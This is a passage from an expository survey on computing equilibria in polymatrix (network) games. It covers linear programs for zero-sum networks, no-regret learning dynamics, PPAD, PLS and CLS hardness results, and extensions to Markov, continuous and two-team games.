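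They turned the network into a two-player game. As in the hardness proof, two representatives each name a client and an action, but here both act for all the players. A side game keeps them from neglecting any client, and here it is a version of rock-paper-scissors with large stakes instead of hide-and-seek. The clients stand in a circle, and a representative wins the side game by naming the client just before the one the other representative names. If the number of clients is odd, the only equilibrium of the side game is for both representatives to name every client equally often. If it is even, we can add an idle client.

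The resulting game is zero-sum and treats the two representatives alike, so by exchangeability both can play the same equilibrium strategy. Each client's part of this strategy is then nearly a best response to the other clients' parts. Higher stakes improve the approximation, and once it is good enough, a second linear program that keeps the same supports finds an exact equilibrium.

Ilan Adler then pointed out that the side game is unnecessary if the linear program requires each representative to name all the clients with equal probability. Cai and Daskalakis used this idea two years later for games that are zero-sum only in total. Their two-player game, which they called the lawyer game, need not be zero-sum, but it becomes so when both lawyers divide their probability equally among their clients. Ozan Candogan noticed that their program could be rewritten in terms of the original players'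 payoffs, which produced the short program above.

### From a zero total to zero on every line

A game can be zero-sum in total without being pairwise zero-sum. Cai, Candogan and colleagues give the example of evaders who each choose an exit, and inspectors who each watch one exit in their own district. An inspector earns 1 for every evader caught, and an evader who escapes earns 1. The payoffs add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. But the total on a single line can vary. With one evader and two inspectors, P and Q, the payoffs on the line between the evader and P add up to 1 if the evader chooses an exit in P's district, and 0 otherwise.

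We can repair this by moving payoffs from one line to another. The evader now always gets 1 point on the line with P, and she gives a point to whichever inspector catches her. Payoffs then always total 1 on the line with P and 0 on the line with Q, and each player earns the same as before in every outcome.

Cai and Daskalakis proved that such a repair is always possible. Let $T(r, s) = A^{ij}_{rs} + A^{ji}_{sr}$ be the total on the line between i and j when i plays r and j plays s. If everyone else's actions stay fixed, the rest of the game's total is a part that depends only on r, plus a part that depends only on s, plus a constant. The whole is always zero, so T must also be a term in r plus a term in s, which implies

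$$T(1,1) + T(r,s) = T(1,s) + T(r,1).$$

The conversion replaces player i's table on the line by

$$B^{ij}_{rs} = T(1, s) - A^{ji}_{sr}.$$

In words, i's new payoff is the total payoff on the line if i had played the first action, minus j's original payoff. Player j's table changes in the same way. The new total on the line is T(1, s) + T(r, 1) − T(r, s), which by the identity above equals T(1, 1) whatever the two players do.

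To check that all payoffs stay the same, we start from the outcome where everyone plays their first action, because the old and new tables agree there. Suppose one player, j, switches to another action. By the identity, each neighbour's payoff changes by the same amount in both games, and the payoffs of players who are not neighbours of j do not change. Since the payoffs in each game sum to zero, j's own payoff must also be the same in both. We can reach every outcome by switching one player at a time, so the payoffs always agree. Subtracting a constant from each line's payoffs then makes the game pairwise zero-sum, with the same equilibria.

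We can check whether a polymatrix game is zero-sum without going through every outcome. A game with ten players and five actions each has almost ten million outcomes. Cai, Candogan and colleagues test whether a switch by a single player can ever change the total payoff. When a player switches from action s to action r, the change in the total is a sum of terms, each depending on one neighbour's action. We can therefore find the largest possible change by choosing, for each neighbour, the action that makes its term largest. In the example, this takes 200 small calculations, one for each player and ordered pair of different actions. If the largest change is always 0, the total is constant, and evaluating a single outcome shows whether it is zero.

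### Correlated play and learning

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action for each player from a known joint distribution and privately recommends it to that player, and no player gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one particular action. For example, the mediator could toss a coin and send Ana and Cleo to North and Ben to South if it lands heads, and swap the cafés if it lands tails.

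For any coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum polymatrix game, let $\hat{x}_i$ be the probabilities with which the mediator recommends each action to player i. Cai, Candogan and colleagues proved that if all players randomise independently with these probabilities, they play a Nash equilibrium. In the example, each player tosses their own coin, which is the equilibrium (0, 0, 0).

Let $w_i$ be player i's expected payoff under the mediator. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays s earns a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, so correlation between the neighbours' actions doesn't affect the player's expected payoff, which is $u_i(s, \hat{x}_{-i})$. By the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, this is at most $w_i$. Hence $\hat{x}$ and the $w_i$ satisfy the linear program's constraints. The $w_i$ add up to zero, so the solution is optimal and $\hat{x}$ is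 a Nash equilibrium. The proof fails for the two friends who prefer North because their payoffs don't add up to zero. Both following the same coin toss is a correlated equilibrium for them, but each following a separate toss is not an equilibrium.

This result explains why simple learning methods find equilibria in these games. Suppose the players repeat the game for T rounds, adjusting their strategies along the way. A player's cumulative regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)$, is what the best single action would have earned over all rounds minus what the player earned. A no-regret algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than T, whatever the other players do. If all players use such algorithms, the history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

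Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, give an exact formula. If $\bar{x}$ is the profile of average strategies, then

$$\sum_i \Big( \max_s u_i(s, \bar{x}_{-i}) - u_i(\bar{x}) \Big) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_i \mathrm{Reg}_i(T).$$

By linearity, an action's payoff against the average strategies equals its average payoff over the rounds, so the best-response terms are the same on both sides. The players' actual payoffs sum to zero on both sides, so they drop out.

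The speed depends on the algorithm. In multiplicative weights, each player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's latest payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The cumulative regret grows like $\sqrt{T \log m}$, so the regret of the average strategies shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and each additional correct digit takes a hundred times as many rounds. An optimistic version counts the latest payoffs twice, using them as a prediction of the next round's payoffs. When all players use it, the regret of the average strategies shrinks like $1/T$, and each additional digit takes ten times as many rounds. For ten players with five actions each and payoffs in a range of length 1, the bound of Cai, Luo and colleagues guarantees a 0.01-Nash equilibrium after about 29,000 rounds. Linear programming is better suited to high accuracy,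 but learning needs no central computer, and no player has to know anyone else's payoffs.

Fictitious play, an older method, has no such guarantee of speed. Each player plays a best response to the others' average past behaviour. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that in two-player zero-sum games its error after $T$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Wang refuted this in 2025 with a ten-by-ten game where the error shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, even if no player ever faces a tie between best responses.

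### Does the play itself settle down?

The average can converge while the players' strategies keep moving. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo continuously adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their own payoffs, so that a changes at the rate b + c, b at the rate c − a, and c at the rate −(a + b). Then a² + b² + c² changes at the rate

$$2\big[a(b + c) + b(c - a) - c(a + b)\big],$$

which is twice the total payoff and therefore zero. The quantity a − b + c doesn't change either. From the starting point (0.6, 0, 0), the colleagues' strategies circle forever around the equilibrium (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) at a constant distance, and only their average approaches it.

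In separate rounds, however, if all three players take steps of size η at the same time, each round multiplies the squared distance from the line of equilibria by 1 + 3η², so their strategies spiral outwards until they reach the limits at 1 and −1. Multiplicative weights also drifts to the boundary in two-player zero-sum games. When strategies have no limits and players update one after another, each responding to the newest strategies, play stays on bounded orbits if the steps are small enough. Xue and Bailey (2026), in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, note that the average then converges at the rate 1/T, even in networks. *AltGDA Achieves Global $O(1/T)$ Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) establishes the same rate for two players who choose probabilities.

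*From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games* (2026), by the same pair, explains why networks behave like two-player games. In suitable coordinates, every pairwise zero-sum game without bounds on strategies splits into independent two-player games, in which one player earns ωuv and the other loses it, and some directions in which nothing moves. The café game splits into one such game with ω = √3, which produces the circling, and one motionless direction, which is the line of equilibria. A convergence rate that holds for all these two-player games therefore holds for every such network, provided all players use the same update rule. Extending this result to probabilities, which have bounds, is still an open problem.

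With optimistic methods, the strategies played in each round can converge, not just their averages. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the left side of the formula for the average strategies cannot be negative, so the sum of the players' cumulative regrets is never negative. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves that two families of optimistic algorithms converge in all games with this property. But convergence can be very slow. For every T, there is a two-player zero-sum game with two actions per player in which optimistic multiplicative weights is still far from equilibrium after T rounds.

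Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace the delay to strategies that give some action a probability close to zero. The algorithm reduces a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium in every round, but only by a tiny amount near such strategies. If the equilibrium plays some action with a small probability δ, the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/δ. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no better analysis of the same algorithm could remove this dependence.

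Cai, Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by having each player run a no-regret algorithm privately and, in round t, play the average of the t strategies the algorithm has produced so far. To update the algorithm, a player needs what each action would have earned against the others' latest private strategies, which nobody played. The player can calculate this because payoffs are linear. For example, if an action earned 0.5 in the first round and 0.4 against the averages in the second, it would have earned 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 against the second private strategies alone. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private algorithm, the play itself converges at the rate (log m)/T in every zero-sum polymatrix game, for a fixed number of players.

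The calculation is correct only if every player follows the scheme. A player whose opponents don't follow it can track their own regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if that regret grows faster than it should.

Convergence is much slower if players see only the payoff of the action they took, because they must repeat each strategy many times to estimate the payoffs of the other actions. Cai, Luo and colleagues prove a rate of about $T^{-1/5}$ for zero-sum polymatrix games in this setting, so halving the error takes roughly 32 times as many rounds. For two players, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) adapts the method and improves the rate to about $T^{-1/4}$, which reduces the factor to 16.

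## How far does the zero-sum method extend?

The linear program for zero-sum polymatrix games works because the products of two players' probabilities cancel when we add up the payoffs. These products can cancel even if the payoffs don't sum to zero, so the method also covers games with private costs and games whose players measure their payoffs on different scales.

### Private costs

Suppose every two-player game in the network is zero-sum, but each player also has a cost or reward that depends only on that player's own strategy. Player i's payoff is then

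$$u_i(x) = f_i(x_i) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} x_i^T A^{ij} x_j.$$

With finitely many actions, $f_i$ is a list of one number per action, and $f_i(x_i)$ is their average under the mixed strategy $x_i$. The payoffs now add up to $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, which is usually not zero.

To repair this, we pick some other player k and subtract $f_i(x_i)$ from k's payoff. Player k has no influence over $x_i$, so the subtraction shifts the payoffs of all k's strategies by the same amount and leaves k's regret as it was. Once we have done this for every i, the total is zero. The game is still polymatrix, because the subtracted amount is a payoff table on the line between k and i in which all of k's rows are equal. In terms of the original payoffs, the program becomes

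$$\min_{x,\,w} \sum_i \big(w_i - f_i(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge u_i(s, x_{-i}) \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } s.$$

Take the three colleagues who pay each other, and suppose that North is now a long walk for Ana and costs her one point. With a, b and c defined as before, the program minimises

$$|b + c - \tfrac12| + |c - a| + |a + b| + \tfrac{a}{2}.$$

The minimum is again 0. Without the walk, Ana and Cleo could go to North with any probability, as long as it was the same for both. With it, Ana always goes to South, Ben always goes to North, and Cleo goes to South with probability at least 3/4. If Cleo went to North with probability above 1/4, Ana would have enough company there to make the walk worthwhile.

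*Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (2025) uses linear programming duality to prove that an equilibrium exists in the two-player case. The results on no-regret learning also carry over, for any number of players, because the subtraction does not change any player's regret.

### One weight per player

Suppose Ana counts every point she wins or loses as two. The payoffs no longer add up to zero, but her preferences are the same, and halving her payoffs restores the zero-sum game. In general, we can multiply all of player i's payoffs by a positive weight $\lambda_i$ without changing the equilibria. If some choice of weights makes the total payoff zero, or a sum of private terms, the linear program solves the weighted game and therefore the original one. The weights do affect approximate solutions, because a regret of $\varepsilon$ for player i in the weighted game is a regret of $\varepsilon/\lambda_i$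 in the original.

Suitable weights are easy to find if they exist. For each line of the network, let

$$D^{ij}_{rs} = A^{ij}_{11} + A^{ij}_{rs} - A^{ij}_{1s} - A^{ij}_{r1}.$$

This number measures how much i's gain from switching from action 1 to action r changes when j switches from action 1 to action s. The weighted total on the line is a term in i's action plus a term in j's action exactly when

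$$\lambda_i D^{ij}_{rs} + \lambda_j D^{ji}_{sr} = 0 \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and } s.$$

This is the identity that Cai and Daskalakis proved for the lines of a zero-sum game, applied to weighted payoffs. The payoff tables are known and the weights are the unknowns, so the equations are linear. We also require every $\lambda_i$ to be at least 1. This excludes the useless solution in which all weights are zero, and any solution with positive weights can be scaled up to meet the requirement. The test is therefore a linear feasibility problem, a linear program with nothing to optimise. Ten players with five actions each give at most 720 equations in ten unknowns.

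The test finds weights whenever they exist. Only the payoffs on the line between i and j depend jointly on their two actions, so payoffs elsewhere in the network cannot cancel an interaction on that line.

The first café game fails the test. Ana and Ben both want to meet, so their two D's have the same sign and no positive weights can make them cancel. The line between Ben and Cleo also fails, because Ben cares where Cleo eats but she doesn't care where he eats, so his weight would have to be zero.

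### Networks of strictly competitive games

A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their strategies, either both payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that any such game can be turned into a zero-sum game by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive factor and adding a constant. Linear programming therefore solves two-player strictly competitive games. But Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding an equilibrium in a network of these games is PPAD-complete.

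Their proof uses strictly competitive games to imitate a coordination game, in which both players receive the same payoff A. The games with payoffs (2A, −A) and (−A, 2A) are both strictly competitive, and together they give each player A. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in networks that mix coordination games with zero-sum games, so this imitation would be enough to prove hardness for strictly competitive games if the same two players could play both games with each other.

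A polymatrix game has only one line per pair, so Cai and Daskalakis replace each player with twins. Players u and v become $u_0, u_1$ and $v_0, v_1$, with these games between them:

| Line | Payoff to the u twin | Payoff to the v twin |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ and $v_1$ | 2A | −A |
| $u_1$ and $v_0$ | 2A | −A |
| $u_0$ and $v_0$ | −A | 2A |
| $u_1$ and $v_1$ | −A | 2A |

If twins always play the same mixed strategy, each of the four players receives 2A − A = A. A go-between makes the twins match, as in the copying gadget, but here it does so by playing a zero-sum game with large payoffs against each twin. If one twin plays an action more often than the other does, the go-between's best response gives that twin a large loss for playing it. The go-between changes the twins' payoffs by equal and opposite amounts, so the strategy they share must still be a best response in the original game.

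Player weights cannot in general make these networks zero-sum. Suppose the line between i and j carries a zero-sum game with payoffs multiplied by $c_{ij}$ for player i and by $c_{ji}$ for player j. The weights make this game zero-sum again only if $\lambda_i c_{ij} = \lambda_j c_{ji}$, so crossing the line from i to j multiplies the weight by $c_{ij}/c_{ji}$. Going around a cycle must lead back to the starting weight, so the ratios along the cycle must multiply to 1. Lines on which neither player's preferences depend on the other's action impose no condition. Conversely, if the ratios multiply to 1 around every cycle, we can give one player weight 1 and work outwards, since every route to another player gives the same weight.

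Similarly, if a trader can exchange money around a loop of currencies and end up with more than they started with, no single list of prices fits all the exchange rates. In the twin construction, the walk from $u_0$ to $v_1$, $u_1$, $v_0$ and back to $u_0$ doubles the weight at every step, so the ratios multiply to 16.

Suitable weights always exist on a tree because it has no cycles. Linear programming therefore solves every strictly competitive network that is a tree, although polymatrix games with arbitrary payoffs are PPAD-hard even on a path. Cai and Daskalakis point out that linear programming also solves strictly competitive networks with cycles if all the scaling factors are equal.

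A game that fails the test can still be easy to solve. Suppose Ana counts double against Ben, Ben against Cleo, and Cleo against Ana. The ratios multiply to 8, so no weights exist, but we can still find an equilibrium by trying the 27 combinations of supports.

### Why the payoffs must come from pairs

Without pairwise payoffs, a zero total does not make it any easier to find an equilibrium. Cai (2010), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Zero-Sum Games and Coordination Games*, explains this by adding a third player to an arbitrary two-player game with payoff tables R and C. The third player has a single action and receives $-R_{rs} - C_{rs}$ when the others play r and s, so all payoffs add up to zero. The original players' incentives do not change, so any equilibrium of the new game gives an equilibrium of the old one. Finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games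 is therefore as hard as in arbitrary two-player games, where the problem is PPAD-complete.

The linear program fails because the new player's constraint, $w_3 \ge -x_1^T (R + C)\, x_2$, contains products of the first two players' probabilities and so is not linear. A polymatrix game could express the third player's payoff only if each entry of $R + C$ were the sum of a term that depends only on the first player's strategy and a term that depends only on the second's. The two-player game would then already be zero-sum apart from a term in each player's payoff that depends only on that player's own strategy, and it could be solved without a third player.

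### Games that are nearly zero-sum

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, study games in which each player's payoff at every outcome is within δ of their payoff in a constant-sum polymatrix game. They prove that if each player randomises independently, using their own action probabilities from any coarse correlated equilibrium, the resulting strategies form a 2(n+1)δ-Nash equilibrium. Constant-sum games can be treated just like zero-sum games here.

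The proof bounds the players' regrets in the nearby game, then converts that bound to the original game. A deviation that gains nothing in the original game gains at most 2δ in the nearby one, because the payoffs before and after the deviation can each be off by δ. When the players randomise independently in the nearby game, their regrets therefore add up to at most 2nδ, and no player's regret exceeds that amount. Converting this bound to the original game adds another 2δ. With three players and δ = 0.01, the result is a 0.08-Nash equilibrium.

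We can still compute a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, for example with no-regret learning, but δ limits the accuracy however long the algorithm runs. If we know the nearby game, we can get better accuracy by solving it with the linear program. Its exact equilibrium is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the original game, where 2δ is 0.02 in the example.

MacQueen and Wright find the closest such game with another linear program, whose unknowns are the new payoff tables and a constant total for each line. It has two constraints for every player at every outcome, so a game with ten players and five actions each needs more than 195 million. The program's size is polynomial in the size of the normal form but exponential in the number of players. We can shorten the program if the original game is itself polymatrix, because the largest error in i's payoff from an action is then the sum of the largest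 errors on i's lines. With one extra variable for each line, action and direction of error, we no longer need separate constraints for every outcome.

MacQueen and Wright also ask how a learned strategy fares against new opponents. This matters because equilibrium strategies in zero-sum networks need not be max-min strategies. If each pair of players in the nearby game is within γ of an equilibrium of their own two-player game, a player can lose at most (n−1)γ + 2δ when the opponents change their strategies. When Ana, Ben and Cleo all toss coins in the game without the walk, γ and δ are both zero, and Ana expects 0 whatever the others do.

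The experiments used a three-player version of Leduc poker, a game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. The strategies came from CFR+, a no-regret method for sequential games such as poker. Near these strategies, the game was on average within δ = 0.009 of a constant-sum polymatrix game, with γ = 0.004. The strategies were always 0.013-Nash equilibria or better, in the game's payoff units. The whole game may be much further from zero-sum polymatrix, since the measurements cover only the part that CFR+ reaches. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on shared conventions.

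### Games that move between states

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine their rewards and the probability of moving to each possible next state, where they play again. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, assume that the rewards in every state form a zero-sum polymatrix game and that a single player controls the move to the next state. Both the network and the controller may differ from state to state. For these games, they find an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the numbers of players, actions, states and rounds and in 1/ε.

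The method works backward from the last round, where each state is an ordinary zero-sum polymatrix game. In the round before, each player adds the expected value of the next state to the current reward. These values add up to zero across the players, so the total remains zero. If player c controls the move to the next state, the expected next value for player i depends only on c's action, so it can be written as a payoff table on the line between i and c, or as a term that depends only on i's own action if i is c. Each state in each round needs one linear program, so a game with 100 states and ten rounds needs 1,000.

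In *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) build algorithms on this backward calculation, known as value iteration. They also determine exactly when the pairwise structure is preserved for every possible list of next-state values. With more than two players, the probability of each next state must be a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, as if one player were drawn at random and only that player's action counted. Every player with such a term must have a line to all the others. If no player has such lines, the probabilities must not depend on the actions.

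With two controllers, the players' separate strategies from a coarse correlated equilibrium may no longer form a Nash equilibrium. In a counterexample by Kalogiannis and Panageas, two players each earn 1/20 for taking a certain action, but if both take it, the game moves to a state where each loses 1/2. A third player with no choices makes the payoffs sum to zero. A mediator can have exactly one of the two take the action each time, which earns each of them 1/20 in expectation. If they toss separate coins instead, both sometimes take the action and each expects −13/160, so either would do better by never taking it, which earns 0. Kalogiannis and Panageas leave open whether a different kind of fast algorithm exists.

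Games without a last round are harder to solve. When each round's rewards count β times as much as the previous round's, Kalogiannis and Panageas cut the game off after log(1/ε)/(1−β) rounds, or about 46 for β = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The resulting strategies depend on the round as well as the state. Park and colleagues prove that finding a stationary equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the state, is PPAD-hard unless the network is a star, even for approximate coarse correlated equilibria. For stars, they show that a form of fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium.

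### Infinitely many strategies

Players who divide a budget or choose a location have a continuum of actions. Votroubek's thesis *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games* (2026), based on papers with Tomáš Kroupa and Sara Vannucci, extends the linear program to zero-sum networks with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded strategy sets. The proof is almost unchanged, but uses Glicksberg's theorem in place of Nash's. However, the program's variables are now probability distributions over infinitely many actions, and it has a constraint for each action, so a computer cannot solve it directly.

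Continuous games can also have equilibria that are hard even to write down. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007) describes Gross's example of a zero-sum game whose payoffs are ratios of polynomials. In its only equilibrium, each player randomizes over infinitely many points and chooses any single point with probability zero.

Polynomial payoffs avoid this problem because some equilibrium then has finite supports. They also make the program easier to handle. If Ana's payoff contains the term $x_1 x_2^2$, Ben's mixed strategy affects that term only through the average of $x_2^2$. A finite list of such averages, called moments, can therefore replace each distribution. The constraint on $w_i$ now requires a polynomial to be nonnegative on player i's strategy set. One way to guarantee this is to build the polynomial from sums of squares and the polynomials that define the set.

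Votroubek turns these conditions into a sequence of semidefinite programs, which generalise linear programs by requiring certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Each successive level allows polynomials of higher degree. The program at any fixed level has polynomial size, but nobody knows a good general bound on the level needed, so the method has no polynomial-time guarantee.

Intervals are an exception. Parrilo showed that two-player zero-sum polynomial games on intervals can be solved with a single semidefinite program. The same reasoning works for networks, because each constraint involves a polynomial in one player's action, with coefficients that are linear in the neighbours' moments. Under mild technical conditions, solvers can then approximate the equilibrium to high accuracy in polynomial time.

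In Votroubek's tests, a three-player game on the interval from −1 to 1 took about ten milliseconds. A security game with two attackers, two defenders and four targets took much longer because each player had to divide resources among several targets. Computing the payoffs took three seconds, but recovering the strategies required a higher level with more than 25,000 constraints and took six minutes. For continuous games that are not zero-sum networks, Votroubek instead solves a growing sequence of finite games.

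## What happens when some players share interests?

Two players can solve a coordination game by finding the largest entry in its payoff table, since both always receive the same payoff. In a network of coordination games, each player must use one action with all neighbours, and an action that suits one neighbour may not suit another. Even so, a sequence of improving moves always ends at an equilibrium. Networks that mix coordination games with zero-sum games are as hard to solve as polymatrix games in general, even when the players form two opposing teams.

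### When every pair agrees

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo now all want to eat apart. Ana and Ben each earn 3 points if they choose different cafés, Ben and Cleo each earn 2, and Ana and Cleo each earn 1. They all start at North and earn nothing. Cleo moves to South and gains 3. Ana then gains 2 by moving to South too, because avoiding Ben is worth more to her than avoiding Cleo. Nobody can then gain by moving.

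Let Φ be the sum of the payoffs on all lines, counting each line once. In the example, Φ rises from 0 to 3 and then to 5, each time by exactly the mover's gain. This happens in every coordination network because a switch by player i affects only i's own lines, and the total on those lines is i's payoff. Φ therefore changes by the same amount as i's payoff. A function with this property is called a potential. Every improving move raises Φ and there are finitely many outcomes, so the moves must end at a pure equilibrium.

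The argument works only if the two players joined by a line benefit equally from coordinating. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, study one-sided coordination, as when phone customers save money if the people they call use the same operator. These games may have no pure equilibrium, even though no player wants to differ from another.

Even with a potential, the improving moves may take exponentially long. Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a coordination network is PLS-complete. They start from the local version of Max-Cut, which asks for a division of a weighted network into two sides so that moving any single node does not increase the total weight of the lines between them. In the corresponding game, each node chooses a side, and both ends of a line earn its weight if they choose differently. The potential Φ is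 then the total weight between the sides, so the pure equilibria are exactly the solutions of the local Max-Cut problem.

Approximate equilibria are easier to reach. If players move only when they gain at least ε, each move raises Φ by at least ε. With n players, at most d neighbours each and payoffs between −u and u on every line, the players make at most ndu/ε moves. For 100 players with three neighbours each, u = 1 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 30,000 moves.

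With two actions, the hard cases involve neighbours who want to differ. If all neighbours want to match, we can start with everyone at South and let players move to North whenever they gain by it. Each move makes North more attractive to the others, so nobody wants to return to South, and play reaches an equilibrium after at most n moves. Deligkas and colleagues show that a minimum-cut algorithm can also find the outcome with the highest potential in such networks, while the same task is NP-hard when neighbours want to differ.

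Random noise in the payoffs also makes a pure equilibrium easier to find. Smoothed analysis measures the expected running time after a little noise is added to payoffs chosen by an adversary. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta proved in 2020 that, when the number of actions per player is fixed, finding a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time by this measure if every two players interact, and quasi-polynomial time (roughly n to the power log n) on other networks.

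Finding a mixed equilibrium of a coordination network can't be harder than finding a pure one, because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. The problem therefore lies in PLS as well as PPAD, and so in CLS. Cai and Daskalakis took this as a hint that a fast algorithm might exist. Later work proved two closely related problems CLS-complete. In 2021 Babichenko and Rubinstein proved this for games in which all players share one payoff, but the payoffs in those games depend on groups of up to five players. In 2024 Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues proved it for finding a stationary point of a quadratic polynomial on a cube, meaning a point where no small move within the cube lowers the polynomial to first order. Their polynomials contain squares such as $x_1^2$, which cannot arise in a polymatrix game because no player plays against themselves. It still appears to be open whether a polynomial-time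 algorithm can find mixed equilibria in coordination networks.

### Adding zero-sum pairs

Any two-player game is the sum of a coordination game and a zero-sum game. If the payoff tables are C for player u and D for player v, both with u's actions as rows, the two parts are

$$\left(\frac{C + D}{2},\ \frac{C + D}{2}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\frac{C - D}{2},\ \frac{D - C}{2}\right).$$

A network with two lines between each pair of players, one for a coordination game and one for a zero-sum game, could therefore reproduce every polymatrix game. Cai and Daskalakis use only one line per pair by replacing the players with the twins $u_0, u_1$ and $v_0, v_1$ and their go-betweens, as in the proof about strictly competitive games. They put the coordination part on the lines $u_0v_0$ and $u_1v_1$, and the zero-sum part on $u_0v_1$ and $u_1v_0$. So finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete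 even if every line carries either a coordination game or a zero-sum game.

The copying gadget shows why zero-sum lines alone are not enough. Its go-between w reads the number stored by player u by earning 1 when both play action 1. Player u earns nothing from this, so it has no reason to change. In a zero-sum game, u would lose whatever w earns, and would want to play action 1 less often. Adding coordination removes this side effect. When both play action 1, the coordination part gives each player ½ and the zero-sum part moves ½ from u to w, so w still earns 1 and u breaks even.

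The players in this construction form three teams: the first twins, the second twins and the go-betweens. Team-mates play only coordination games, and opponents play only zero-sum games. The problem is therefore PPAD-complete for three teams. The construction does not work with two teams, because the twins must be on opposing teams and their go-between must oppose both of them. The two-team case stayed open for fifteen years.

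### Two teams

In a two-team game, one team tries to lower a shared score U and the other tries to raise it. Each player controls only their own mixed strategy. If no lines connect team-mates, the game is an ordinary zero-sum network and linear programming solves it, as *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) points out. If team-mates could randomise jointly, each team would act as one player in a two-player zero-sum game. Von Stengel and Koller introduced team games in 1997 to study players who share a goal but cannot coordinate perfectly, such as employees of a company.

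Suppose Ana and Ben are a team. Each gains 3 points if they meet and loses 3 if they don't. Cleo wins a point from each of them she meets and pays a point to each she misses. With a, b and c defined as before (1 for North, −1 for South, 0 for a coin toss), the score is

$$U = c(a + b) - 3ab.$$

Cleo wants to raise it, and Ana and Ben want to lower it. Her best response turns c(a + b) into |a + b|, so the team faces the landscape

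$$f(a, b) = |a + b| - 3ab.$$

The lowest points of f are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where f = −1. It also has a shallower local minimum at (0, 0), where f = 0, and a saddle on each side of that, at (⅓, ⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓). Each of these five points gives a Nash equilibrium when combined with the right strategy for Cleo. At (0, 0) she tosses a coin, and at the other four she goes where Ana and Ben are more likely to be. The equilibria are five separate points, which don't form a convex set, so they can't be the set of optimal solutions of a linear program.

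Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, apply the same idea to every two-team polymatrix game in which the members of one team, the adversaries, have no lines between them. An adversary's best-response payoff is the largest of several linear functions of the other team's strategies. As in the linear program for zero-sum networks, we can replace it with a variable that must be at least as large as each of them. This leaves a quadratic function to minimise under linear constraints. Any stationary point gives an equilibrium, so we don't need to find the minimum, which may be hard. The adversaries' probabilities are the constraints' multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint stops the function from decreasing further at that point. Finding a stationary point is in CLS, so finding an equilibrium of these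 games is too.

They also proved that the problem is CLS-hard, starting from the quadratic polynomials on a cube. One team-mate controls each variable, and a term such as $x_1x_2$ becomes a coordination game between two of them. To handle a square $x^2$, the reduction adds a team-mate who controls a copy x′, and replaces the square by the product xx′. An adversary with strategy y then adds

$$T\,(x' - x)\left(y - \tfrac12\right)$$

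to the score, where T is large. (The exact version shrinks the copy slightly to keep it away from 0 and 1.) The adversary profits from any difference between x and x′, and in doing so pushes them back together.

The copy must also preserve slopes, since these determine the stationary points. The slope of x² is 2x, but the slope of xx′ with respect to x is only x′, which is about x. The adversary adds the missing x. The slope of xx′ with respect to x′ is x, so x′ can stay in place only if the adversary cancels that slope. The adversary pushes x and x′ equally hard in opposite directions, so this also adds x to the slope with respect to x, for a total of about 2x.

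### Fast for a few digits, slow for many

This hardness result concerns exponentially small ε. For moderate ε, Hollender and colleagues use gradient descent to find an ε-Nash equilibrium in time proportional to 1/ε², times a polynomial in the size of the game. Each step lowers the objective by at least a fixed multiple of ε² until the algorithm reaches a point that is stationary to within ε. The number of steps is bounded because the objective can decrease only by a limited amount. If ε is $2^{-n}$, the bound is proportional to $4^n$, which is exponential in n. This is consistent with CLS-hardness, which is evidence only against algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of ε.

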